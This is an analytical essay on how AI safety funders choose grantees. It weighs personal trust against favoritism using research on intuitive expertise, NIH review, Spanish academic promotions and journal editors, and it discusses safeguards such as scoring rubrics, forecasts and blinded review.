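An experienced grantmaker may reply that she has learned to recognize good researchers, even if she can't explain how. Psychologists have studied many experts with such a skill, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when to believe them. Klein had spent his career studying skilled intuition in people such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied the errors people make when they trust their intuition. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on most points.

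Researchers studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses' soft information was accurate, though at first they could not say how they knew. When the researchers asked about specific cases, they found that the nurses had noticed a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Kahneman and Klein think such intuition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must be able to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses met both conditions, since sick babies show early symptoms and a nurse finds out within days whether a baby was ill. People who forecast political events decades ahead meet neither. Larrick and Feiler state much the same requirements in *Expertise in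 Decision Making* and add that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

Feeling certain is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would perform in combat. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, an experience he called the illusion of validity.

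Experience often seems not to make people skilled at choosing other people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that listed personnel selectors and college admissions officers among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience. Yet *Applicants’ Faith in Recruiters’ Intuition Predicts Process Favorability* (2023), based on 345 people, suggests that job applicants think recruiters are much better than ordinary people at judging candidates from résumés and interviews.

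Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment despite its uncertainty, because a skilled player who loses many hands still wins more over time. A defender of hits-based giving could argue that a funder may have the same kind of skill even if most of her grants fail. But a poker player sees the result of each hand within minutes and can play thousands of them. If 10 percent of one officer's grants became hits and 5 percent of another's did, a funder would need the results of about 435 grants by each officer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even Coefficient Giving would need years to make that many AI safety grants, and longer to see their effects.

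In some environments, feedback teaches people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease. A funder can also make her own hunches come true, though with less harm. The researcher she trusts gets a salary, assistants and an office near other researchers. Three years later he has published a good deal, while the stranger she turned down has taken a job in another field. She may conclude that she was right about both, although the grant could account for the whole difference.

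Kahneman and Klein also offer a warning about the banking evidence, citing personal loans as a case in which formulas should replace loan officers. They report that lenders who made the change got faster and fairer decisions at lower cost. This fits Drexler and Schoar's finding in Chile that losing a loan officer hardly affected borrowers with good credit scores. But a formula needs a measurable outcome and many similar past cases. A funder choosing among new approaches to alignment has neither, so she has to rely on her judgment, whether or not it is good.

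### Whether AI safety grantmakers can learn from their grants

Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that grantmakers in AI governance, which concerns laws and institutions, have almost no way to improve. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed for lack of money after Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and other funders turned it down, and he wanted funders to spend more on advocacy like his. He had also helped run grant competitions for homelessness services for five years, so he had seen another way to choose grantees.

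He argues that a funder who pays for malaria programs can see which ones reduced malaria, and so learn which of her methods for choosing programs work. But AI governance grants are meant to prevent a catastrophe that will either happen or not, perhaps many years from now, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late to choose differently. In the meantime, a grantmaker can count a paper's citations or ask whether other researchers liked it, but neither shows that the paper made a catastrophe less likely. Even careful and intelligent grantmakers cannot get better through practice if they never see how well they did.

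Green-Lowe also looked up the careers of AI safety staff at five large funders. He found almost no one who had made grants outside effective altruism, and concluded that the staff had mostly invented their methods or learned them from each other. That makes the lack of feedback more worrying, although learning to choose good homeless shelters would not necessarily teach someone to choose good research.

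His financial interest is a reason to check his account of the funders, but it does not weaken his argument about feedback, which anyone could have made. One grant manager partly agreed with him. The manager had once hoped to estimate how much each grant would lower the risk of catastrophe, but told Green-Lowe that doing so had proved very hard and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on best guesses.

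The argument overstates how little grantmakers can see. Governance groups draft bills, which legislators adopt or ignore. A funder can find out whether officials read a report and whether they changed a rule because of it, and Green-Lowe himself wanted funders to choose and track such measures. He thought many of the funders' grants were poor and that advocacy would do more good than research, but if the argument is right and nobody can tell which governance grants worked, he cannot point to results to support those views either.

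Coefficient Giving's claim to have learned from a decade of AI grants is more hopeful, and some of this learning must be real. Over ten years, a funder sees which founders hired well, which researchers finished their work and which grantees reported bad news promptly. It can compare these results with what its staff expected. An officer who badly misjudged a founder's ability to manage people will usually find out within a year or two.

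The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of results. Coefficient can learn a lot about a grantee's competence and something about their honesty, but much less about whether the research it funded will matter, and Green-Lowe's argument is about that part of a grantee's judgment. He was also writing about governance, whereas Coefficient's technical grants often produce experiments that outsiders can repeat.

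Feedback on the easier questions can make an experienced funder overconfident about the harder ones. Kahneman thinks this happens to finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. They get frequent evidence that they are good at some tasks, usually short-term ones, but they learn about their long-term failures late and from evidence that is hard to interpret. A grantmaker who has correctly predicted that 30 organizations would grow may feel equally sure that a 31st is working on the right problem.

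A funder could try to check her opinion of a researcher by reading his finished research and judging it herself. But if her opinions of him and his work both depend on her taste, they will agree whether or not her taste is good. If taste accounts for 80 percent of the variation in each rating and the rest is random, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.8. She will seem to be an excellent judge of people even if her taste has nothing to do with the true value of research.

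Defenders of personal trust ask funders to rely on people because nobody can tell which projects are good. But a funder learns whose judgment is good largely by seeing how the projects they chose turned out. The harder those results are to judge, the more she needs people with good judgment and the harder it is to identify them. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier model because it assumes that she knows how accurate her impressions are.

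The dilemma is a matter of degree, since feedback can be late or partial rather than absent. Funders can now judge some old bets. For example, Jan Leike's team can measure progress on supervising AI systems, so a funder could ask who saw promise in that work before anyone could measure it. She would also need to count those people's failed bets, because in a field with hundreds of researchers, some will have been right by luck.

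### Judging people on neighboring tasks

A funder can best avoid this mistake by judging people on tasks that are close to the research she cares about but have results she can see. She could ask applicants to predict the outcomes of experiments before anyone runs them, or give them a paper with a known but unpublished error and see who finds it. She could ask the acquaintance who works on supervising AI to use his method on problems whose answers she knows and he doesn't.

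These tasks come closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions because they give quick feedback and a funder can repeat them often. Strangers can do them as easily as friends can. If one person predicts 80 percent of experimental results correctly and another predicts 60 percent, about 80 predictions from each give the funder the same chance of detecting the difference as 435 grants did before.

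Funders already do something like this. Asya Bergal judged people who wanted to move into AI safety by the standards of the fields they came from, and Nuño Sempere found that applicants who had done similar work before seemed to do better. The grades experiment also shows the value of past results, although its old and new tasks were nearly the same.

The main objection is Kahneman and Klein's observation that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar. An auditor who is good at checking accounts may be poor at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know which companies will do well but not which shares are cheap. Similarly, a researcher who is excellent at predicting next month's experiments may have no special insight into which line of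 research will matter in ten years.

How much this weakens the method depends on the correlation between skill at the neighboring task and skill at choosing good research directions. Suppose a funder picks the top 10 percent of applicants on the neighboring task. On average, they will be about 1.75 standard deviations above the applicant mean on that task. If the correlation is 0.5, they will be about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean at choosing research directions. If it is 0.2, they will be only about 0.35 above, and if it is zero, the funder has learned nothing about how well they choose.

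She can't measure this correlation in alignment research, because she would need to know who had chosen the right directions. She could estimate it in an older field, such as machine learning or molecular biology, by testing whether scientists who were good at predicting experiments also tended to choose problems that proved important. The result might not carry over exactly to alignment, but it would be better evidence than feeling that she knows someone. Her personal impressions would also have to correlate with good research judgment to be useful, and that correlation is no easier to estimate.

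Neighboring tasks can also show whether researchers know the limits of their own skill. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their errors, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. A funder could include some questions that nobody can answer and see which applicants say they don't know. She would learn more from this than from how sure an applicant sounds about his own project.

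Some research has little related work that would help a funder judge it. The mathematician who wants to define what it means for a system to have a goal can prove theorems, and other mathematicians can check them. The program officer could learn from this that he is a better mathematician than his rivals. But she could not learn whether he had chosen the right thing to define, even from knowing him for six years.

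## Studies that separate knowledge of a candidate from favoritism

If a program officer gives most of her grants to people she knows, she may be using what she has learned about them to choose well, or she may be favoring them over better applicants she doesn't know. Her list of grants could look the same in both cases. Economists who study grants, promotions and journals have tried to tell the two apart by looking at what the chosen people went on to do.

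### How an outcome test works

An outcome test compares the later results of connected and unconnected people whom the same evaluators selected. If the connected people do better, the evaluators probably learned something useful through the tie, and if they do worse, the evaluators probably held them to a lower standard because of it.

Suppose a foundation makes 40 research grants, 20 to people its staff know and 20 to strangers. Five years later, judges who don't know which grantees the staff knew rate 12 of the acquaintances' projects as successful and 8 of the strangers'. The staff seem to have known something that helped them choose. If the numbers had been 6 and 10, the staff would seem to have funded some acquaintances they would have rejected if they hadn't known them. With only 40 grants, chance could easily produce either gap, so real studies need many more.

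An outcome test still works even if acquaintances get grants far more often than strangers, as they would from an unbiased funder in a hard-to-judge field. But it requires a record of which applicants the judges knew. The Howard Hughes comparison grouped scientists by who funded them, not by their ties to the judges, so it was not an outcome test.

### Reviewers who know an applicant's work

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are both better judges of research close to their own and biased in its favor. NIH bars reviewers from decisions about their co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues, so Li studied an intellectual tie instead, counting an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

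Li (2013) described the method in detail in a draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which covers 93,558 applications for R01 project grants between 1992 and 2005. Good scientists get more citations, so related applicants would tend to be better even if the reviewers knew nothing special about them. To get around this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who served for four years, and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar publication records, but permanent members had more influence because they wrote more of the first assessments and attended every discussion.

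In simplified form, she estimated

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × tie + d × (tie × quality)

The term c is the advantage a related applicant has at any level of quality, which Li interprets as bias. The term d is the extra effect of quality on the decision when the applicant is related, which she interprets as expertise. A well-informed and fair committee would have a positive d and a c of zero.

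Li also needed to measure the quality of the applications that NIH rejected. R01 applicants usually describe research that is nearly finished, so she looked for papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Her measure of quality was the number of citations those papers eventually received. Some NIH institutes had more money than others, so some applications were funded while others with the same score were not. The funded ones did no better on Li's measure, which suggests that it captured the quality of the application and not the effect of the money.

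Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent. Bias accounted for about 0.5 points, as much as an applicant would gain if quality improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the committees also recognized good work better when they had a related permanent member. Every 100 additional citations raised an unrelated applicant's chance by 0.67 points and a related applicant's by 1.09 points.

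Li then simulated the committees' decisions as if they had treated related applicants as unrelated. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications. In the published article, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 percent.

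This is good evidence that a funder can lose by insisting on neutral judges, but the loss is small. The draft reports much larger differences between committees. An application one standard deviation better was 13.3 percent more likely to get funding at a committee three quarters of the way up the ranking, but 1 percent less likely at one a quarter of the way up. Choosing better evaluators may therefore matter more than deciding whether to let them judge work close to their own.

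### Evaluators chosen by lottery

Economists had an unusually good chance to study closer ties in Spain, where between 2002 and 2006 anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a public university had to pass a national exam in their discipline. Ministry officials chose the seven evaluators by drawing balls from a drum. Two candidates might each have a former thesis adviser among the eligible evaluators, with only one of the advisers drawn. Since the draw could not favor better candidates, any difference in the two candidates' chances had to come from having an adviser on the panel.

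Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used this lottery to compare different kinds of ties. Their 2012 working paper of the same title covers 967 exams and almost 32,000 applications, of which about 11 percent succeeded. Spain had conflict-of-interest rules, but professors rarely followed them. Of 832 evaluators whom the lottery assigned to judge their own doctoral students, only 22 stepped down.

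| Candidate's tie to an evaluator | Rise in the chance of promotion | Research record of those promoted, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 points (78%) | Worse before and after |
| Colleague at the same university | 4 points (35%) | Worse before and after |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on the candidate's thesis committee | 2 points (19%) | Better afterward, mainly among associate professors |

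The later record combines publications, citations and work on thesis committees over the five years after the exam, adjusted for age. New associate professors with a weak tie had later records 0.25 standard deviations better than those of others who were promoted. Across both ranks, the advantage was only marginally significant.

The evaluators who helped their own students and co-authors were overlooking weaknesses that anyone could see in the candidates' records. They might have known that the candidates had better work on the way, but the next five years showed no sign of it. They might also have known that a candidate taught well or was generous to colleagues, which publications would not show. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that this could explain the whole advantage, because eligible evaluators had said in a survey that journal publications mattered most. People don't always decide the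 way they say they do, so this argument is weaker than the evidence from the candidates' records.

The same study found that candidates in small disciplines had more strong ties to evaluators and that each strong tie helped them more, which is discouraging for a small field like AI safety. Evaluators with better research records favored their connections about as much as other evaluators did, so a funder cannot assume that excellent researchers will be impartial.

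*Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) reanalyzed the Spanish exams without using any later results. When evaluators know something about a candidate that is not in the file, their decisions look more random to an outsider who has only the file. In another invented example, 10 percent of strangers with weak files and 50 percent of strangers with strong files pass. If the evaluators simply favor their friends, friends might pass at rates of 20 and 65 percent. If they have private information instead, the rates might be 15 and 45 percent, because they know that some friends are better than their files and others are worse.

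Bramoullé and Huremović found strong evidence of private information in the exams for associate professor, when candidates' ability was still uncertain. In the exams for full professor, they found strong favoritism but no evidence of private information. This agrees with the results from later publications. In Italian promotions, they found favoritism at both ranks and only weak signs of private information about candidates for associate professor.

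Their method assumes that evaluators interpret what they know correctly. An evaluator who relies heavily on a worthless impression will also make decisions that look random to someone who sees only the file. The method can therefore show that evaluators rely on private impressions, but only later results can show whether those impressions are any good.

### Editors and their colleagues

Journal editors often handle papers by people they know, and for a long time the evidence suggested that they used their knowledge of these people well. *Favoritism versus Search for Good Papers* (Laband and Piette, 1994) found that editors occasionally published poor papers by colleagues and former students, but that on balance their connections helped them attract papers that were later highly cited.

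In *Networks and productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) studied over 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals. An editor's university colleagues published about twice as many papers in the journal during the editor's tenure as in other years. These papers also received more citations than others in the journal, even excluding self-citations and citations from the same journal.

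An earlier draft, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2012), found that articles by an editor's colleagues or past co-authors averaged 52 citations, compared with 31 for other articles. Much of this gap arose because editors of leading journals tend to work with leading economists. After adjusting for the university, the journal and the year, the citation advantage of colleagues' papers fell to between 10 and 20 percent. Colleagues did not publish more in other journals during the same years, so they had probably not just become more productive.

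A later study, *Network effects or rent extraction* (2022), disputes the usual explanation. It covers editorial board members, a broader group than editors, at 106 economics journals between 1990 and 2011. Their departments published more in the journal while they served, but the board members themselves wrote or co-wrote 73 percent of the extra papers. If the same share applied to the doubling that Brogaard et al. found, papers by editors' colleagues alone would have risen by only about 27 percent. The study found no evidence that board members discovered good papers by colleagues that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Papers that board members wrote alone in their own journals received fewer citations, which looks more like favoritism toward themselves.

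Carrell, Figlio and Lusher also cast doubt on the favorable view that editors use their connections well. In submissions to a single journal, they found that editors were less likely to reject a paper without review if they had once been the author's colleague or had attended the same doctoral program. They also found some evidence that published papers by better-connected authors received fewer citations. The favorable view is therefore much less secure than it seemed in 2014.

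### Why some ties help and others hurt

A reviewer who has cited an applicant's papers knows the work well but may never have met the applicant. If they haven't met, the reviewer has no friendship to protect, although he may gain if his own subject gets more money. A thesis adviser knows the applicant much better but has years of loyalty to him and often benefits from his success. The adviser's extra knowledge is worth less if he already has a strong reason to say yes.

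The weak ties that seemed to help in Spain also involved the candidate's work. A thesis committee member reads one piece of research closely and hears its author defend it. A funder could learn as much about a stranger in a few days.

Personal knowledge of a candidate also matters more when the public record is short, which would explain why ties were more informative about candidates for associate professor than for full professor. This supports the case for personal trust in funding alignment research, since many alignment researchers are young and have published little.

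Differences in closeness cannot fully explain these results, because ties between university colleagues worsened promotion decisions in Spain but may have improved the selection of papers at economics journals. One possible reason is that editors want their journals to be highly cited, so publishing a friend's weak paper hurts them. A Spanish evaluator served on a temporary committee and could hope that a colleague would return the favor. Bramoullé and Huremović think such exchanges were widespread in Spain at the time. A foundation that funds a friend's weak research in a field without agreed standards may suffer little from the mistake, because few people can tell that the research is weak.

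Two of Oliver Habryka's 2019 grant recommendations show the difference. He had read the public writing of the student who worked on impact measures, so his knowledge resembled that of Li's reviewers. He knew the researcher in his group house much as a Spanish professor might know a close colleague. The Spanish results are a reason to worry more about the housemate's grant. But none of these studies measured friendship, and advisers and co-authors have professional interests in a candidate that a housemate may not have.

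### What the average result can hide

In the invented example, 12 of the 20 acquaintances succeeded, compared with 8 of the 20 strangers. Suppose 10 of the acquaintances were outstanding and all of them succeeded, while only 2 of the other 10 did. The staff chose the outstanding 10 very well, but the other 10 succeeded at half the rate of the strangers. The staff may have funded those 10 as a favor, and we couldn't tell from the acquaintances' high average.

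Average outcomes can hide favoritism, as the earlier model of a hard-to-judge field shows. Suppose the funder's impressions of people she knows are about 0.6 points too high on average. An impression has a weight of 0.47 in her final estimate, so she overestimates their ability by about 0.3 points. She will fund about 16 percent of her acquaintances, almost twice as many as she should. Yet average ability will be about 1.1 among both the acquaintances and the strangers she funds, because her better information about acquaintances offsets her bias toward them. An outcome test would find no difference, even though she accepts acquaintances whose expected ability is as low as 0.7 and rejects strangers whose expected ability is below 1.

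She could avoid this mistake by comparing only the acquaintances and strangers who barely qualified, but she would need to have scored every applicant before deciding. Li's method also helps because it estimates bias and expertise separately instead of showing only which is larger.

The measure of success can be biased as well. Li points out that if scientists cite established people because they are established, a committee that favors them will seem to have chosen well. Excluding self-citations, as Brogaard and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because a whole field can favor whatever is in fashion. In AI safety, the people who cite a researcher, offer him a job or recommend him for another grant may all belong to the funder's circle. If they underrate an outsider's approach, the outsider will seem to have failed.

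A tie can also improve results after the decision. Bramoullé and Huremović note that an outcome test works only if being selected has the same effect on the measured success of connected and unconnected candidates. A funder may give a friend introductions and frequent advice along with the grant, but give a stranger only the money. If the friend then does better because of that help, the funder may wrongly credit her own judgment in choosing the friend.

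The outcome test also cannot count people who never applied, so reviewers could pass it every year while their field lost those people. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority group or a rural college might look at a "very clubby" field and decide not to enter it.

### Running the test on AI safety grants

It is unclear whether any AI safety funder has run an outcome test, even privately. Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund did not report separate results for acquaintances and strangers, so it was not an outcome test.

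A funder would need to record, before each decision, which staff members knew the applicant and how. "Used to live together" and "has read two of her papers" should be separate entries, since the Spanish and NIH results suggest that these kinds of ties affect decisions differently. If staff described their ties afterward, they might remember knowing the successful grantees better than they actually had.

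The funder would also need people outside its circle to judge the results without knowing which researchers had ties to it. These judges could check whether experimental findings held up, but they might disagree about a new definition of what it means for a system to have a goal as much as the original reviewers did. If they did, the funder could not tell from the test whether it had chosen well.

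Following rejected applicants would make the test much more informative, as it did for Li. The funder could ask outside judges to rate work that applicants finished at about the time they applied, which would avoid both the long wait and the effects of the grant. But this works best for applicants who already have research under way, and the funder would learn little about a newcomer whose main contribution is still years off.

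Assigning evaluators partly by chance would also help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses several evaluators in each round. If it drew lots to decide which of them assessed each application, some applicants would happen to get an evaluator they knew and others would not, much as in Spain.

A large funder may make enough grants to compare acquaintances' projects with strangers'. If 60 percent of acquaintances' projects succeed and 40 percent of strangers' do, a funder needs about 97 grants to each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total of 194 is fewer than Coefficient Giving made for AI safety in 2025. But if most of Coefficient's grants went to people its staff knew, it might have too few strangers to compare. A funder that cares only about rare major successes would need several hundred grants to each group.

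Bramoullé and Huremović's method might suit AI safety better in one respect, because it doesn't require agreement about which research succeeded. A funder could check whether written applications predict its decisions less well for acquaintances than for strangers. If so, its staff are relying on something they learned outside the application, though what they learned could be wrong.

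## Checks on trust-based grantmaking

An outcome test may show a funder that her staff favored their friends, but only years later, so she also needs checks that work before she makes a grant. Several exist, but one that catches favoritism may not catch a mistake her whole circle shares, or help a good researcher outside the circle whom nobody noticed.

### The safeguards in Karnofsky's essay

In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky listed five safeguards against the bias that friendships can cause. Staff would:

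1. tell the people deciding on a grant about any relevant connection;
2. look hard for opposing views and the best counterarguments before deciding;
3. understand the most important issues themselves, as far as practical, instead of relying on friends and advisers;
4. ask themselves how their relationships might be distorting their view;
5. get input from colleagues with no conflict of interest or social tie.

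Disclosure lets approvers give a friend's recommendation less weight, though they have to guess how much less. Looking for opposing views corrects a one-sided case and takes only a few conversations, but the investigator still chooses which critics to call and how seriously to take them. Understanding the issues firsthand protects against errors shared by a group of friends, but it takes the most time of the three, since learning a field well can take years.

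Questioning one's own judgment takes almost no effort and is probably the least effective check. Kahneman still felt sure of his assessments of officer candidates after learning that those assessments were almost useless. Review by a colleague with no ties to the applicant protects better against affection, but the colleague may depend on the grant investigator for the facts and may hesitate to oppose a coworker's favorite grant.

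All five safeguards are internal, so outsiders cannot see whether staff followed them or if the safeguards ever changed a decision. Karnofsky also did not give unconnected colleagues a veto. He expected Open Philanthropy would still sometimes want to make a grant that many of its friends supported and few outsiders found interesting.

Readers could check some of this themselves until August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped describing personal relationships on its grant pages. It cited privacy and a change in its thinking about what was important to share. The privacy argument is partly reasonable, since a disclosure can reveal who is dating whom. But a funder could protect individuals and still publish how many grants each year went to close friends of its staff, and how many of those were reviewed by a colleague with no connection to the recipient.

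The present rules are stricter than the 2016 list. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and other ties that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, so the investigator isn't the only one judging how serious the conflict is. The remedy may be to have the investigator tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant.

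The remedy depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and there may not be one in a field where most people know each other. Coefficient Giving also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests they consider acting as observers instead. In 2017, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board was one of the main reasons for the grant. Outsiders can't judge how well the policy works because it doesn't include figures on how often the legal team chooses each remedy.

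The Long-Term Future Fund relied more on public disclosure. In *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy, the fund expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people or organizations its managers already knew. Few conflicts would therefore block a grant or remove a manager from the decision, but the managers would try to disclose all relevant ones. Habryka, for example, disclosed that an applicant was his housemate. Such disclosures give donors a reason to discount a recommendation, but they do not by themselves ensure that someone neutral judges the grant.

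Financial conflicts of interest are easier to remove than personal ones. When the fund closed in 2026, it sent some of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka had started while he was one of the fund's managers. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Lightcone waived its fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver did not address friendships between grantmakers and recipients.

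### The dispute over scoring rubrics

Jason Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group closed after several AI safety funders turned it down, wanted those funders to adopt written scoring rubrics. A rubric lists what a funder is looking for, how many points each item is worth and what an applicant must show to earn them. It is meant to stop evaluators from changing their standards to suit an applicant they like.

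Green-Lowe helped run grant competitions for homelessness programs. A program that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. When he could not measure something, he described it in detail and averaged the ratings of independent judges. The organizers then published the scores.

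He argued that an evaluator can still favor a friend under this system, but only by giving the friend plainly unearned points, which most people who work for charities would find distasteful. Rubrics also help applicants. In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy cited doubts about his group's "political aptitudes" but did not define them or explain how it had assessed them. He said he might have declined the job, or changed the group's work, if he had known in 2023 what funders expected.

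Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record, strategic judgment and awareness of risks, but weighed them "holistically" rather than assigning points. Green-Lowe would let funders overrule a total score if they wrote down why.

Hiring research offers some support for his position. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a set standard. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores from structured interviews correlate at about 0.42 with job performance, compared with about 0.19 for unstructured ones. But employers can observe job performance within months, so they can learn which questions to ask. A funder of alignment research has to choose her criteria with much less feedback.

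One grantmaker objected that applicants would game explicit targets. If funders scored advocacy groups on meetings with Congress, groups might schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that faking a clean kitchen is seldom easier for a restaurant than cleaning it. This is a good answer for homeless shelters and perhaps for lobbying, but it is weaker for research without agreed standards, where a proposal can sound important and well reasoned without being either.

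A funder could reduce gaming by writing the rubric before reading any applications and keeping it private. She would still have to apply the same standard to friends and strangers. Applicants would lose the guidance Green-Lowe wanted them to have, but they would also know less about what to fake.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund raised a different objection, that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different principles and so had no universal criteria to publish. A shared rubric might have turned their distinctive judgments into a compromise, which Karnofsky also wanted to avoid. Green-Lowe's suggestion that each manager write a separate rubric largely answers this objection. Applicants would not know which manager's rubric applied to them, but donors could check whether each manager was consistent.

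Rubrics need not cost much. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend about half a percent of its AI governance grants, or at least $600,000 a year, on designing and explaining rubrics. A smaller donor might pay an analyst $50,000 to write criteria and run one round of grants.

In a grant rubric, the wording of a criterion matters more than the number of points it carries. If the rubric awards five points for "good judgment", a program officer can give an acquaintance all five because she admires him. If it awards them for ending a project when the results turned bad, an acquaintance who dropped two such projects can earn points for them, and so can a stranger who supplies similar evidence.

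### Why one score is not a rubric

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 description of its process, a principal investigator studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add scores, and the application passed if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, then rose to 2.9 as money ran short. In the year to March 2023, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications.

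Averaging scores limits how much one manager can help a friend, but not by much if only a few people vote. Suppose the investigator gives a friend's application +5 and two colleagues each give it +2. The average is 3.0, so it passes, although neither colleague thought it good enough. Three managers who each gave +3 would produce the same average, so nobody could tell from the average alone which application had broad support and which depended on a friend.

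A single score also combines the project's importance, the applicant's competence and everything else the manager noticed. Green-Lowe complained that managers could choose a number between −5 and +5 without connecting their decisions to stated principles. A rubric would show whether an applicant lost points for a weak plan or for being unfamiliar to the manager.

The fund's managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and took less care in scoring those far above or below it. They did not claim that the scores were precise, so a score of 4 did not mean that a grant was twice as valuable as one that scored 2. Focusing on borderline applications was a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but it makes the scores less useful for comparing grants later.

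The scale remained in use after the fund stopped making its own grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same range, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. That fund invites its other managers to read the investigator's assessment as well as the application before they give their own scores. This saves time, but an enthusiastic assessment can influence every later score. A fund could avoid this by having one colleague score the application before seeing anyone else's opinion.

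### Forecasts, blinded work and outside referees

A funder can check her confidence in people by writing down forecasts before she makes a grant. Each forecast needs a probability, a date and a result that someone else could confirm, such as "There is an 85 percent chance that he releases the code by June." She can later see whether the things she called 85 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time, and whether she was wrong more often about friends than about other people.

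This kind of overconfidence can show up after fairly few forecasts. Suppose the program officer makes 20 separate forecasts about people she knows, each at 90 percent, and only 14 come true. If 90 percent were the right figure, 14 or fewer would come true only about 1 percent of the time.

Each forecast takes a few minutes to make, plus the time to check it. Open Philanthropy reported in 2022 that several hundred forecasts its staff had made about grants were fairly well calibrated overall. Longview Philanthropy says it includes numerical predictions of key outcomes when it recommends a grant to donors. Green-Lowe noted that it was unclear whether Longview also makes them for applicants it rejects. Longview would learn more if it did, because a funder who makes forecasts only for the applicants she favors can't find out whether she underrates the others.

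Forecasts work best for results that arrive within a year or two, so even a good forecasting record is little evidence of whether a grantmaker can tell which projects matter.

A funder can use blinded samples of work to guard against the halo effect. Someone removes the names from several applicants' papers, code or answers to a common task, and a reader scores them. The funder can then compare these scores with her impressions of the applicants.

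The US National Institutes of Health tested anonymized review on 1,200 grant applications, in an experiment that Richard Nakamura and colleagues published in 2021. Reviewers scored applications from Black and white scientists both in their ordinary form and with identifying details removed. White scientists scored better on the ordinary applications. Removing the details cut the gap by about half because white scientists' scores got worse, while Black scientists' scores did not change. Reviewers may have been favoring white scientists because of who they were, or the editing may have made some of their better-written applications worse. Reviewers could also still guess some identities.

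Blinding takes the time of an assistant and at least one outside reader. It also excludes legitimate evidence, such as a researcher's habit of admitting mistakes. A funder can still use that evidence if she gets the blind score first and considers what she knows about the person afterward.

A grantmaker who asks for references learns more from people whose errors are unlikely to match her own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly asked for suggestions of new evaluators for its 2026 rounds, and of networks in which to look for them. By contrast, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced an earlier program with about five evaluators, chosen partly because their networks included applicants and referees. Such evaluators can quickly find out what an applicant is like to work with, but they may all have heard the same stories about that applicant.

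A funder could use one referee who has worked with the applicant and another with a different employer, adviser and source of funding. The outsider may dislike the applicant's whole approach, so it is safer to ask narrow questions than to ask for an overall opinion. For example, a mathematician who has never thought about AI safety can say whether a proof is correct and new, even if he cannot say whether it will help.

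### Several people with their own budgets

In regranting, a funder gives several people, called regrantors, their own budgets and lets them choose the grants. The funder still relies on personal trust, but can reach researchers whom only one regrantor knows. A regrantor can also fund an idea that a committee would reject.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators do something similar, making fast grants before a slower group of evaluators, called recommenders, considers the same applicants. The fund reports that in the 2025 round, the group's recommendations covered about $7.1 million of the Speculators' grants. In other cases, the Speculators gave more than the group later recommended, by about $0.6 million in total. For example, the Center for AI Safety received a speculation grant of about $434,000 and a final recommendation of $289,000. The Speculators therefore seldom gave much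 more than the group recommended, but this agreement between evaluators does not show that the projects succeeded.

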